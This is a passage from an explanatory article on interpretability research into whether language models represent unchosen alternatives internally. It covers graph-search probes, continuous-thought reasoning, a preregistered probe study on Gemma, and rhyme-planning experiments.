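The mutual information for the unused route is 0.8 log₂(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 log₂(0.1/0.25), or about 0.28 bits. For the decoy it is about 0.03 bits, which gives a ratio of 9.6. The ratio can be large even when the amount of information is small. Here the activation code provides only 0.28 of the one bit needed to identify the unused route.

### More information about the unused route than the decoy

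Ustaomeroglu and colleagues calculated this ratio on graphs that the models had solved correctly:

| Path length | Training | Ratio of unused route to decoy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Next-token | 7.60 | 0.92 |
| Short | Multi-token | 6.29 | 0.88 |
| Long | Next-token | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Long | Multi-token | 1.82 | 0.85 |

All four ratios are above one, which the researchers read as a sign that the models are "branch-aware". At each path length, the more accurate model also had the higher ratio, but there were only two such comparisons, and the ratios varied between training runs by up to 0.78. The researchers found no consistent difference between the two kinds of training.

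The fall from about 7 to below 2 is hard to interpret because the measurement also changed. There are too many long paths to give each its own code, so on the long graphs the researchers measured the information about each intermediate node separately and took the average. This average does not measure whether the nodes form a route.

Even on short paths, the coding may favour the unused route over a decoy. Every correct route ends at node 2, so there are 26 × 25 = 650 possible routes for 512 codes, or about 1.3 per code. A decoy can end at any unused label, so there are 26 × 25 × 24 = 15,600 possible decoys, or about 30 per code. A decoy's code therefore specifies less of its path, which could lower its score regardless of what the model computes.

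Sampling error probably doesn't explain the result. Estimates of mutual information from a limited number of counts tend to be too high. If this bias adds a similar amount to both figures, it pulls their ratio towards one.

### Connectivity or alternatives under consideration

The edge list contains the two correct routes and the decoy, so the full activations identify all three. The ratio shows which of them can still be identified after heavy compression. Only the correct routes reach the goal, and a model has to use that difference to solve the task, so one would expect its activations to reflect it.

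A network could get a high ratio without finding any route. The researchers never attached side branches to the goal, so every neighbour of node 2 lies on a correct route. In the nine-edge example, a network can find those neighbours, 9 and 6, by looking for edges that contain a 2. Storing only these two labels would reduce the possibilities for the unused route from 650 to 48, because its last intermediate node must be 9 or 6 and its other one can be any of 24 labels. The network would gain log₂(650/48), or 3.8 bits, about the unused route but only 0.36 bits about the decoy, which cannot contain either label. The ratio would be about 10 before any compression, higher than the 7.60 in the experiment, although this network has not connected either route to the start.

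The trained models do more than this, since they usually write a correct route. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also found that on short paths the prompt activations carried more information about the second intermediate node than the first. They suggest the model may work backwards from the goal, although storing the goal's neighbours would produce the same pattern.

The training task also rewards having information about both routes. Either correct route could be the target, so if both are targets equally often, the best prediction after "1" is 50% for node 5 and 50% for node 14. The measured activations come from before the model writes "1", so they contain information slightly beyond the probabilities of the next token. But a model can prepare two possible first steps without having worked out, compared or rejected the rest of either route.

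A better decoy would reach the goal but not the start, such as a side path 2–22–19. If the activations contained as much information about this path as about the unused route, the result would reflect closeness to the goal. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

The experiment therefore supports the claim that the activations of small models trained only on this task can contain parts of a specific unchosen path. It gives little evidence that the models compare routes.

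### How one vector can hold several search frontiers

A model might keep alternatives open more easily if it never had to choose a word. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced Coconut, which feeds an activation back into the model as its next input. They began with a GPT-2 model that wrote out its reasoning. Over successive training stages, they replaced the first written step, then the first two, and so on, with one or more of these activations, called continuous thoughts. They computed the training loss only on the remaining text.

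Hao and colleagues tested Coconut, which reasons in continuous thoughts, on ProsQA. Each ProsQA problem encodes a graph in sentences such as "Every lempus is a rorpus" and asks which of two categories someone belongs to. Coconut scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for a model that wrote its reasoning. To examine Coconut's reasoning, they interrupted the continuous thoughts and made the model write the next step in words. In one problem about Alex, "lempus" was the most likely next category after one continuous thought, with a probability of 0.33. After two, "rorpus" led with 0.87, although in this graph it followed from "grimpus", not "lempus". They compared this to breadth-first search, which explores all routes one step at a time.

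A spread of probabilities over possible next words is what any language model has. Coconut's extra possibility is to carry the undecided vector into the next step. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, worked out how this could solve a graph problem. In their construction, the vector after $c$ steps is the sum of the embeddings $u_v$ of every node that can be reached within $c$ steps, scaled to length one:

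$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

On the nine-edge graph, with all edges pointing away from node 1, the vectors would be:

| Steps | Vector |
|---|---|
| 0 | $u_1$ |
| 1 | $(u_1 + u_5 + u_{14} + u_{20})/2$ |
| 2 | $(u_1 + u_5 + u_{14} + u_{20} + u_9 + u_6 + u_{11})/\sqrt{7}$ |
| 3 | The sum of all nine nodes, divided by 3 |

The embeddings are at right angles to one another, so the vector's dot product with $u_2$ shows whether the search has reached node 2. The dot product is zero after two steps and 1/3 after three.

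A transformer with two layers can carry out each step. For each edge, the first layer copies both end nodes to one position in the prompt. In the second layer, the current vector attends to every edge that starts at a node in the sum and adds the node at the other end. A feedforward block then removes small errors and gives every node equal weight.

Zhu and colleagues proved that such a transformer can always identify which of two nodes is reachable in about $D$ steps. $D$ is the graph's diameter, the length of the longest shortest route between any two connected nodes. For fixed-depth transformers that reason in words, the best known result is on the order of $n^2$ steps, where $n$ is the number of nodes. Nobody has shown that these models need that many, so the theorem doesn't establish how large the advantage is. The construction also needs vectors at least as long as the vocabulary, because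 each node has its own direction.

Even in this ideal case, the sum records which nodes the search has reached, but not the paths it took to them. After two steps the sum contains $u_9$, but it doesn't show that the search reached node 9 through node 5 rather than node 14. To recover the route, the model would have to use the edge list again.

### Whether trained models search this way

Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA problems that take three or four steps, with one token for each node. It solved nearly all of them, while a 12-layer model that wrote out its reasoning solved 83%. At the first step, the two-layer model's average attention score was 2.12 for edges that started at reachable nodes and 0.04 for other edges. Its continuous thoughts were more similar to the embeddings of reachable nodes than to those of other nodes, and most similar to the embeddings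 of nodes on the correct route.

The model was trained only on correct routes, yet its vectors also gave extra weight to wrong nodes at the search frontier. This is some of the clearest evidence that a trained model can represent specific alternatives in parallel. By the fourth step, though, the model no longer treated the alternatives equally. Its attention to edges on the correct route averaged 2.23, compared with 0.61 for all edges at the frontier.

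Results for pretrained models are much less favourable. Hao and colleagues had already trained a version of GPT-2 with fixed "pause" tokens in place of the continuous thoughts, so that no vector passed from one step to the next. It scored 96.6% on ProsQA, almost the same as Coconut's 97.0%. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison and found that the pause version also reproduced the search-like pattern in the probabilities. The pattern therefore can't come from feeding vectors back in.

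Aswal and colleagues also removed the continuous thoughts from their trained Coconut model, and its accuracy on the graph problems fell from 98.0% to 97.8%. Because the model might still use its thoughts when they are present, they also ran it on a different problem and inserted the thoughts from the original one. On graph problems, this did nothing to restore the original answer. On arithmetic, inserting all the thoughts together had a large effect, and removing them cut accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%. The intervention can therefore detect thoughts that affect the answer, which makes the null result on graphs more convincing.

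*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) found a similar split between pretrained models and models trained from scratch. In four pretrained models fine-tuned with Coconut's method, removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. In the fine-tuned GPT-2, the final answer was already the leading candidate before the first thought, so the model had apparently solved the problem while reading it.

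Models trained from scratch kept substantial probability on wrong neighbours as well as on the correct next node. Removing its thoughts cut a two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so the removal probably also disrupted how the model answers, and the drop overstates how much of the search happened in the thoughts. Still, these models clearly depended on their thoughts, unlike the fine-tuned ones.

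Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that pretraining itself pushes models to settle on one token. They fed the pretrained model Pythia-1B equal blends of several token embeddings. In the last layers, its provisional predictions became sharply concentrated, whereas those of the same network with random weights stayed spread out. The effect grew gradually during pretraining.

Other tests find more variety in continuous thoughts but no clear search. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, trained a modified Coconut on school maths problems, stopped it after a number of continuous thoughts and sampled 100 continuations in words. For comparison, they did the same after written steps:

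| Steps before sampling | Different next steps after continuous thoughts | Different next steps after written steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 20.4 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 17.2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 15.8 | 1.3 |

Continuous thoughts left far more possibilities open. Cui and colleagues argue that the number of possibilities should keep growing in a breadth-first search, so they take its decline as evidence of pruning. But these counts have the same limitation as any resampling result, because a vector that was merely vague about the next step would also lead to many different continuations. After one step, at least one of the 100 continuations was right on 82% of problems with continuous thoughts and 62% with written steps, but a majority vote was right about 44% of the time in both cases.

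Continuous thoughts do not reliably hold even a single path in full. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied CODI, a related method, on chains of calculations with no branches. CODI trains one model to reason both in written steps and in continuous thoughts, and pushes its activations just before the answer when using continuous thoughts to match those when writing out steps. Liang and Pan could read the intermediate results from the thoughts on chains of two or three calculations, but usually only the last one or two results on longer chains.

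### What sampling a word discards

In ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, sampling prevents a model from passing on a sum of alternatives. Suppose a model has written "1" on the nine-edge graph and its last-layer vector gives nodes 5 and 14 equal probability. Coconut would feed this vector into the next position, where the model could extend both routes. An ordinary model samples one token, such as "5", and the next position receives only that token's embedding. Zhu and colleagues call sampled tokens "collapsed states", a term from quantum mechanics.

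Information about node 14 can still reach later steps in two ways. The edge list remains in the prompt, so the model can find the other route again. And if a layer before the last had already encoded 14 as a possible step, later positions can access that information through attention. In a separate experiment on web text, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that the most recent 16 tokens' activations shared the most information with the model's next decision, but that earlier activations shared some too. This statistical link doesn't show that the model retrieved anything from the earlier activations.

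After writing "5", a model also has little need to look for 14, because the rest of a correct answer is "9 2". Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured the activations on the prompt, before the model had written any of its answer, so their ratios don't show whether the unused route can still be read at later positions, after the model has begun writing the other one.

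## A preregistered search for the unchosen route in Gemma

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained transformers that only searched graphs. Sion looked for an unchosen route in a general-purpose model, Google's Gemma-4-31B, which read a graph in its prompt and picked one of two branches. The study is the strictest test so far of whether anyone can read the content of an unchosen path before a decision. Sion preregistered the probe, the baselines and the criterion for success before opening the test data. The probe failed, so Sion ran two more rounds of experiments to find out why.

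### Picking A or B

Each prompt gives the rules of a graph in which action A leads down one branch and action B down another. An invented example with the same shape is:

| Action | Route | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A | kip → dov → lun → sil | 9 |
| B | mef → tas → rob → wen | 2 |

Gemma has to answer with a single letter, here A. Sion recorded its activations at the last token of the prompt, just before that letter. This token closes an empty thinking block, which the prompt format adds when the model's reasoning mode is off, according to Google's documentation. Gemma therefore writes no chain of thought, and any search has to happen while it processes the prompt. The states on branch B are consequences of an option Gemma did not choose, rather than text it was about to write, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence about forks within written reasoning.

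A model can guess without representing either branch, so Sion first tested whether candidate models could do the task. On graphs with two steps per branch, Qwen3-32B picked the better action only 61% of the time and OLMo-3.1-32B only 55%. Gemma was right on all 60 two-step graphs in its main check, and on 48 of 60 with four steps.

Sion originally planned to decode the last state of the unchosen branch, "wen" in the example. In all 300 pilot graphs, however, this state carried the lowest reward printed in the prompt. A program could find it by looking for the smallest number, without following any route, so Sion dropped the target before measuring any activations. The new target was the second state on the unchosen branch, "tas". This is harder to find, though a reader could still start from the reward of 2 and work backwards through "wen" and "rob".

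### The preregistered result

The probe had to pick the target from the six intermediate states, "kip", "dov", "lun", "mef", "tas" and "rob". It gave each candidate label $c$ a score based on the activation $h$:

$$s(c \mid h) = h^{\top} U V^{\top} e(c)$$

Here $e(c)$ is the average of the vectors Gemma assigns to the label's tokens before any layer has processed them. The learned matrices $U$ and $V$ reduce the activation and the label vector to eight numbers each, and the score is their dot product. With two numbers instead of eight, an activation of (2, 1) would give a label at (1, 0) a score of 2 and a label at (0, 1) a score of 1. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

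Sion made 16 versions, or "worlds", of each graph. The main test used pairs of worlds in which the unchosen branch differed but the correct choice stayed the same, and the probe had to be right in both. The test set contained 293 usable pairs from 200 graphs. To count as a success, the probe had to beat four baselines, with the 95% interval for each difference entirely above zero:

| Predictor | Share of pairs with both worlds right |
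|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activation | 0.020 |
| The average input vector of the prompt | 0.000 |
| The same kind of probe, trained on shuffled targets | 0.020 |
| Elimination, after predicting four of the other states | 0.020 |
| Seven features of the text, plus Gemma's choice of A or B | 0.195 |

The probe beat only the first baseline, so it did not meet the criterion. It got about six of the 293 pairs right, slightly fewer than independent guesses among six labels would (1 in 36, or 0.028). The text baseline, which used no activations and did not trace routes, got about 57 right. Comparing the probe only with chance would not have shown how well the prompt's wording predicted the labels.

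Sion expected the result because the probe had already scored only 0.030 on the development data, against 0.156 for the text baseline. Sion still ran the frozen test instead of changing the probe until it worked, so the reported failure is more credible than a null result from a flexible search.

### An instrument that could not read labels

The probe may have failed because the activation contained nothing readable about "tas", or because the probe could not have detected that information even if it were there. To separate these explanations, Sion tested the probe on easier targets in the development data. It could not reliably identify even the first state on the chosen branch, which is written in the prompt's rule for that action.

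Linear probes could read Gemma's choice from the activations with 0.97 to 1.00 accuracy, depending on the layer, and the difference between the two rewards with about 0.93 accuracy. The weak point was matching an activation to a label. Labels were arbitrary and new in every graph, and the vector for "tas" was the same wherever it appeared. The elimination baseline used the same label vectors, which probably explains why it did no better than the probe.

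Sion then replaced each input vector with Gemma's activation at the label's position in the prompt. This contextual vector can reflect the label's place in the graph, such as "two steps along branch B". With this change, accuracy on the first chosen state rose to about 96%. The best version of the new probe identified the second unchosen state in both worlds for 68.8% of the pairs.

A decoder could produce that apparently strong result by elimination. In the example, only "dov" and "tas" are two steps from the start. If Gemma picks A and a decoder can tell that "dov" is the second state on that branch, the decoder can output "tas" without having read anything about branch B from the activation before the choice.

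Testing on pairs doesn't prevent this. If the other world swaps "tas" and "rob", the second-step states become "dov" and "rob", and removing "dov" leaves "rob", which is again correct. With only two candidates, correctly identifying either the chosen or the unchosen one also identifies the other. Sion built a control that predicted the chosen state and then took the other candidate. It was right in both worlds for 0.818 of the pairs, well above the probe's 0.688.

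The contextual vectors create another shortcut. If the vector for "tas" already encodes its branch and depth, the probe needs only the letter A from the activation before the choice. A control that used just the letter and the label vectors identified the first chosen state perfectly in some settings. On the unchosen target, a control with as many parameters as the probe scored 0.403, but a linear control scored 0.571. Using only the weaker control would have made the probe look far better than it was.

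The task could not show whether Gemma's activations contained the unchosen state or the probe found it by elimination, and a larger sample would not have helped. Sion had already prepared a second preregistered test with the better probe, but suspended it for this reason. The same difficulty arises whenever only two answers are possible, as on the book problem.

### Worlds that differ only on the unchosen branch

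The repair was to redesign the graph so that knowing the chosen route would leave the target open. In the new version, the first state on each branch leads to two chains of equal length. One chain ends in a reward and the other is a dead end. A pair of worlds might differ like this:

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen branch | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Unchosen branch, rewarded chain | mef → tas → hul → … → reward of 2 | mef → rob → hul → … → reward of 2 |
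| Unchosen branch, dead end | mef → rob → nim → … | mef → tas → nim → … |
| Correct answer for the probe | tas | rob |

Only two rules change between the worlds, with "tas leads to hul" and "rob leads to nim" in the first becoming "rob leads to hul" and "tas leads to nim" in the second. The chosen route and the set of labels stay the same, so eliminating "dov" still leaves both "tas" and "rob". Early drafts revealed the answer in another way, because labels on the rewarded chain and the dead end appeared different numbers of times in the prompt. Sion lengthened the dead ends to remove this clue.

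In the "late" version, "mef leads to tas" and "mef leads to rob" come before both changed rules. Gemma attends only to the current and earlier tokens, so its activations at those two labels cannot reflect the later difference. Sion confirmed that these activations were bit-for-bit identical in all 1,000 pairs checked.

A decoder given only Gemma's choice and these label vectors therefore gets the same input in both worlds. It must give the same answer in both, and that answer can be right in at most one, so its accuracy cannot exceed 0.50. Any reliable accuracy above 0.50 would have to come from the activation just before the choice.

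A successful result would still have other possible explanations. Because the full prompts differ, the activation could reflect the changed rules even if Gemma never followed branch B forward. Gemma might instead have worked backward from the reward or stored a general summary of the graph. The design rules out only decoders that lack access to the difference between the prompts.

### Why chance for a pair can be 0.50

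Sion first planned to count a pair as a success only if the probe was right in both worlds, with chance set at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. That calculation assumes that the two guesses are independent. In matched worlds they may not be:

| Relation between the two guesses | Accuracy in a single world | Both worlds right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Always the same label | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always opposite labels | 0.50 | 0.50 |

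The last row does not require any knowledge of the rewarded route. A decoder could simply pick whichever of the two labels comes first in the changed rules. If "tas leads to hul" comes before "rob leads to nim", it picks "tas" in the first world. After the swap, the first of these rules is "rob leads to hul", so it picks "rob" in the second world. Both answers are right because "hul" leads to the reward. If the rule about "nim" comes first, both answers are wrong. When the order is random, this decoder is right in both worlds half the time, although it has no information about where either chain ends.

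In Sion's simulation of such opposite guesses, the original rule produced a false discovery in 100% of datasets that contained nothing to discover. Sion caught the error before collecting activations for the new task and switched to accuracy in single worlds, where chance is 0.50 in every row of the table. Because worlds from the same graph are related, Sion used a randomisation test that took each graph family's average difference from 0.50, flipped the signs at random many times, and checked how often the overall average came out as high as the real one. False discoveries fell to 2.5% for independent guesses and 2.2% for opposite ones, close to the intended 2.5%.

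The same arithmetic applies to any paired test. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked models the same question in two wordings, and give the general limits. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the accuracies on the two wordings, the share $R$ with both right can lie anywhere in the range

$$\max(0,\ A_0 + A_1 - 1) \;\le\; R \;\le\; \min(A_0,\ A_1)$$

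With both accuracies at 0.5, the range runs from 0 to 0.5. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) derives the two chance levels for matching problems. With two items and two options, the chance of getting both right is a quarter if the guesses are independent and a half if they must differ.

### Positive controls and results

A positive control checks that an instrument can detect something known to be there. For this control, Sion required the new probe to identify the first state on the chosen branch, out of twelve candidates, with an accuracy of at least 0.80. In the first run, the probe reached 0.399. It scored 0.479 on the unchosen continuation in the late version, which Sion classed as inconclusive because a miss on a hard target is weak evidence when the probe also misses an easy one.

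Two things had gone wrong. Sion had selected the layer by its performance on the unchosen target, where all the scores were close to chance, so the choice of layer was close to random. The probe also needed more data. Its score on the control rose from 0.394 to 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 worlds to 852. Sion generated 3,000 more worlds, chose the layer by the control instead of the target, and tested the probe on graphs that had played no part in either step:

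| What the probe had to identify | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First state on the chosen branch, out of twelve | 0.886 | 0.855 to 0.915 |
| Rewarded continuation of the chosen branch | 0.756 | 0.720 to 0.795 |
| Rewarded continuation of the unchosen branch, changed rules after the labels | 0.521 | 0.480 to 0.557 |
| Rewarded continuation of the unchosen branch, changed rules before the labels | 0.703 | 0.648 to 0.758 |

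Both controls passed. The probe did not detect the unchosen continuation in the late version, where its result of 0.521 was not significantly above chance (p = 0.18).

However, the controls are easier than the test. Sion's earlier diagnostics had shown that the letter A and the contextual label vectors can be enough to identify the first chosen state, so the probe could score 0.886 without any label-specific information in the activation before the choice. The score of 0.756 covers all versions of the graphs, including some where the label vectors could help. The fairest comparison uses 26 graph families in which the chosen continuation changed while its label vectors stayed identical. There the probe reached 0.712, with an interval from 0.596 to 0.827, and controls without the activation stayed at 0.50. This is evidence that the probe can work under the conditions of the late test, but the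 sample is small and Sion selected these families after seeing the data.

At face value, the comparison suggests that Gemma represents the route it is about to choose in a more accessible form than the one it rejects. Across 25 graph families that allowed both measurements, the chosen route had an advantage of 0.26 (interval 0.12 to 0.40). Sion treats this as a hypothesis for a new study because rules were deliberately placed in the late order only for the unchosen branch, and the two measurements used separately trained decoders.

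The label vectors alone do not explain the score of 0.703. When the changed rules come before the labels, Gemma's activations at "tas" and "rob" can already reflect which of them leads to "hul", but a decoder that used only these label vectors scored 0.445. Adding Gemma's choice raised this to 0.487. The best control, which replaced each activation before the choice with the average activation for that choice, scored 0.517. So the individual activation contributed something, but only in combination with the label vectors. Perhaps the vector for "tas" encoded the link to "hul" while the activation before the choice encoded that "hul" led to the reward.

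This is the study's most positive finding, but it is exploratory. Sion ran the comparison with the controls after seeing the main results, and trained the controls on a mixture of graph versions, which may have put them at a disadvantage on this version. If the finding is correct, information about the unchosen route was present before the decision but spread over several positions in the prompt, so a probe on one activation would miss it.

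### What a failure to detect can exclude

A null result limits how large an effect can be. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) has a simple example, in which researchers restored activations in 13 test cases and the intervention worked in none of them. Zero successes in 13 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 23%. For Gemma, the limit comes from the interval around 0.521. If the probe could read the unchosen continuation in some share $f$ of worlds and had to guess in the rest, its accuracy would be

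$$f + \frac{1-f}{2} = 0.5 + \frac{f}{2}$$

The upper end of the interval, 0.557, corresponds to an $f$ of about 11%. The late test is therefore evidence against a signal that this probe could read in most worlds, but it is consistent with one the probe could read in a tenth of them. Sion considered a final preregistered test on about 600 new graph families but decided against it. If the true accuracy were about 0.52, that test would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting the signal.

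The limit also applies only to one kind of probe, at one layer of one token. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, shows how much the choice of decoding method can matter. In ten of 72 combinations of model and simple task, such as giving a word's antonym, steering produced the right answer although the logit lens could not find it at any layer. A small nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of the ten, so the logit lens had missed information that was there. In the other five, the model may not have computed the answer until it was steered, or every decoder may have missed it.

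The late test also depends on a detail that Gemma doesn't need to keep. The reward of 2 is on branch B whether it lies beyond "tas" or "rob", and it is smaller than 9, so the right answer is A in both worlds. A model could follow both branches to the end, compare the rewards, and keep only the result at the last token. The linear probes did recover the difference between the rewards, but that could also come from the two numbers printed in the prompt.

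Finally, Sion analysed only worlds in which Gemma chose correctly, which excluded about 27% of them in the last round. This makes sense because the study needed to know which branch the model followed. But the excluded worlds may be the ones where Gemma's choice between A and B was closest, and an alternative might be easier to find in those.

### Content, process and guidance

Everything Sion measured concerns content, meaning information in the activations about where an unchosen option leads. Sion keeps this apart from the process that constructs such information and from its guidance of the choice, and proposes a separate kind of experiment for each inference:

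| Contrast | What researchers do | What a positive result would support | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative specificity | Change the unchosen route and hold the choice fixed | The signal follows that route | Tested |
| Resistance to reconstruction | Compare the probe with controls that use the prompt, the choice or the label vectors | Those simpler methods do not explain the signal | Tested |
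| Prospective computation | Make the task require more search and measure how internal activity changes | The model constructs the route in a particular way | Not tested |
| Causal intervention | Alter the representation of the route and measure the effect on the choice | The representation contributes to the choice | Not tested |

Even if both tested contrasts had clearly succeeded, the process would still have been unknown. In rats, whose brain activity inspired Sion's question, a decoded sweep along a path need not be part of a decision. *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space* reports that the sweeps followed a stereotyped pattern while rats foraged, and that they extended to places the rats had never visited.

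Information can also be present in a model without guiding its answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a model had to report a value from its prompt and gave the wrong one. A linear probe on the last layer still identified the correct value 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

An intervention on Gemma would have to target something its decision depends on. Replacing a trace of "tas" with one of "rob" should leave the answer at A even if Gemma had compared the branches, because both lead to the same reward. Changing an internal trace of branch B's reward from 2 to 12 would be more informative. If Gemma uses that trace to compare the branches, its answer should change to B, even though the prompt still gives the reward as 2.

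## Candidate rhyme words before a line of verse is written

Sion's experiments tested what a probe could decode about a rejected branch, but not whether Gemma used that information. Both are easier to study in rhyming verse. A line has to rhyme with the one before it, so a model could have candidate rhyme words ready before it starts writing the line. If it does, researchers can change those candidates and see whether the line changes.

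Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model might have picked "rabbit" only when it reached the last word, or it might have had the word ready before writing "His".

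### Features and attribution graphs

A single component of an activation usually plays a part in many unrelated computations, which makes it hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's feedforward blocks with 30 million units called features. Few features are active at any one token, and many respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word or rhyme sound. In simplified form, the activity of feature $i$ is

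$$z_i = f(w_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

where $h$ is the activation that the feature reads, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned, and $f$ sets low values to zero.

An attribution graph traces how the features active on one prompt contributed to one another and to the output. If feature $i$ has activity $z_i$ and its connection to feature $j$ has strength $v_{ij}$, the arrow from $i$ to $j$ has size $z_i v_{ij}$. For example, if a feature for a rhyme sound has an activity of 2, with connections of 0.6 to a "rabbit" feature and 0.4 to a "habit" feature, it adds 1.2 to the input of the "rabbit" feature and 0.8 to the input of the "habit" feature.

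The graph describes the imitation, not Claude itself, and it doesn't explain how the model's attention patterns arise. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they present are from those successes.

### "Rabbit" and "habit" at the line break

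The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break between the two lines. At that token, before the second line had begun, features for the sound of "grab it" fed into features for "rabbit" and "habit". The model never wrote "habit", so "habit" was a specific ending it had available but did not use.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and inserted a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. They tried this at each token of the prompt, and it affected the line's final word only when they did it at the line break.

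The words before the rhyme changed as well. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce "like". Without "rabbit", the model wrote a phrase that suited "habit" instead of a comparison.

To test how far this generalised, the researchers took a random sample of 25 poems and inserted "rabbit" or "green". The line ended in the inserted word in 70% of cases, which would be 35 out of 50 if they tried each word once per poem. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, the model originally wrote a line ending in "night", but with "green" inserted it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

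"Green" does not rhyme with "light", so the 70% measures how strongly the line break controls the ending, not how often the model has several candidates of its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan.

Suppressing "rabbit" removed something the model had computed and changed the ending, which shows that the model used that information. A successful probe doesn't show this. Inserting "green" is weaker evidence because, like steering a model towards an answer, it adds something the model may not have computed itself.

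The case for "habit" lies between the two. Its features were active in the normal run, and the model used "habit" once "rabbit" was suppressed, as expected of a stored alternative. But the features for the rhyme sound were still active after the suppression, so they may have strengthened "habit" only then. The experiment also doesn't show that the model compared the two words, or that "habit" influenced the line that ended in "rabbit".

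### Rhymes that a probe can read and the model does not use

In three families of open models, *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested separately whether a planned rhyme word can be read from a model's activations and whether the model uses that information. Ma and Rui first trained linear probes to predict the last word of the second line from the activation at the line break. As a control, they trained similar probes on ordinary text to predict the token a given number of tokens ahead. Their accuracy fell with distance, and at eight tokens they did no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies.

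In the couplets, the rhyme word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, yet the probes predicted it far better than they predicted words that far ahead in ordinary text. This doesn't show that the model has already chosen a word, because the first line of a couplet limits the possible endings in a way that ordinary text does not. A probe that can detect "fright" in the activation can predict "night" from the rhyme alone. A stricter baseline would have predicted the most common rhyme for each first line.

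Ma and Rui then used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. They ran each model on two prompts that differed in the last word of the first line, such as "doom" and "dread", and copied activations from the second run into the first. If the second line then rhymed with "dread", the copied activation had affected the rhyme. The table shows how often this happened when they copied every layer at one position, with 100 lines per figure:

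| Model | Probe clearly better at the line break than one token later | Rhyme changed by copying at the last word | Rhyme changed by copying at the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Yes | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Yes | 37% | 1% |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 76% | 1% |
| Qwen3 8B | No | 53% | 2% |
| Llama 3 70B | Yes | 75% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | No | 79% | 0% |

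Only Gemma 3 27B used the rhyme information at the line break. Copying there changed no more than 7% of the lines in any of the other 13 models, although probes could detect the rhyme in several of them.

The high figures for the last word are not evidence of planning. In four of the five prompt pairs, the example of a successful patch came from one of the first three layers, where copying the activation is almost the same as replacing the word in the prompt. These models could look back at "doom" or "dread" when they need a rhyme.

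In Gemma 3 27B, copying activations at the last word stopped changing the rhyme around layer 30, just as copying them at the line break began to change it. Ma and Rui traced this transfer of information to five attention heads, the parts of an attention block that each gather information separately. Copying only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break changed the rhyme in 57% of lines, compared with 63% for copying the whole activation at the best layer. These rates are imprecise because they come from only five prompt pairs.

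Ma and Rui caution that the line break might affect the rhyme only when someone inserts a foreign activation. The last word loses its influence at the same depth, which is some evidence against this, because another position must carry the rhyme from there onwards. A more important limit for unchosen paths is that the researchers counted any word with the new rhyme, so the line break may contain only the sound that the ending needs, without candidates such as "bed".

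Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *What's the Plan?* by steering 23 open models from one rhyme sound to another. Steering at the last word worked in all of them, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. To test whether the middle of the line prepares for the rhyme, they also removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. All the models restored the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line had made that rhyme more likely.

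Hanna and Ameisen reached a more sceptical conclusion after testing Qwen-3 models on 985 opening lines. They count something as a plan only if it both causes the later word and shapes the text leading up to it. The models often identified the rhyme early but seldom used it to shape words well before the rhyme. The two results may be compatible, because a model can prepare for the rhyme in the last few words of a line. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads carrying the rhyme mattered mostly towards the end of the line.

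In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) intervened on a small model, Gemma 2 2B, by inserting a rhyme word at the line break as it composed the last line of a four-line poem. The inserted word opened the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme did not change. In a typical result, "Around the beach he soon found out", the inserted word was "around" and the poem's own rhyme was "about".

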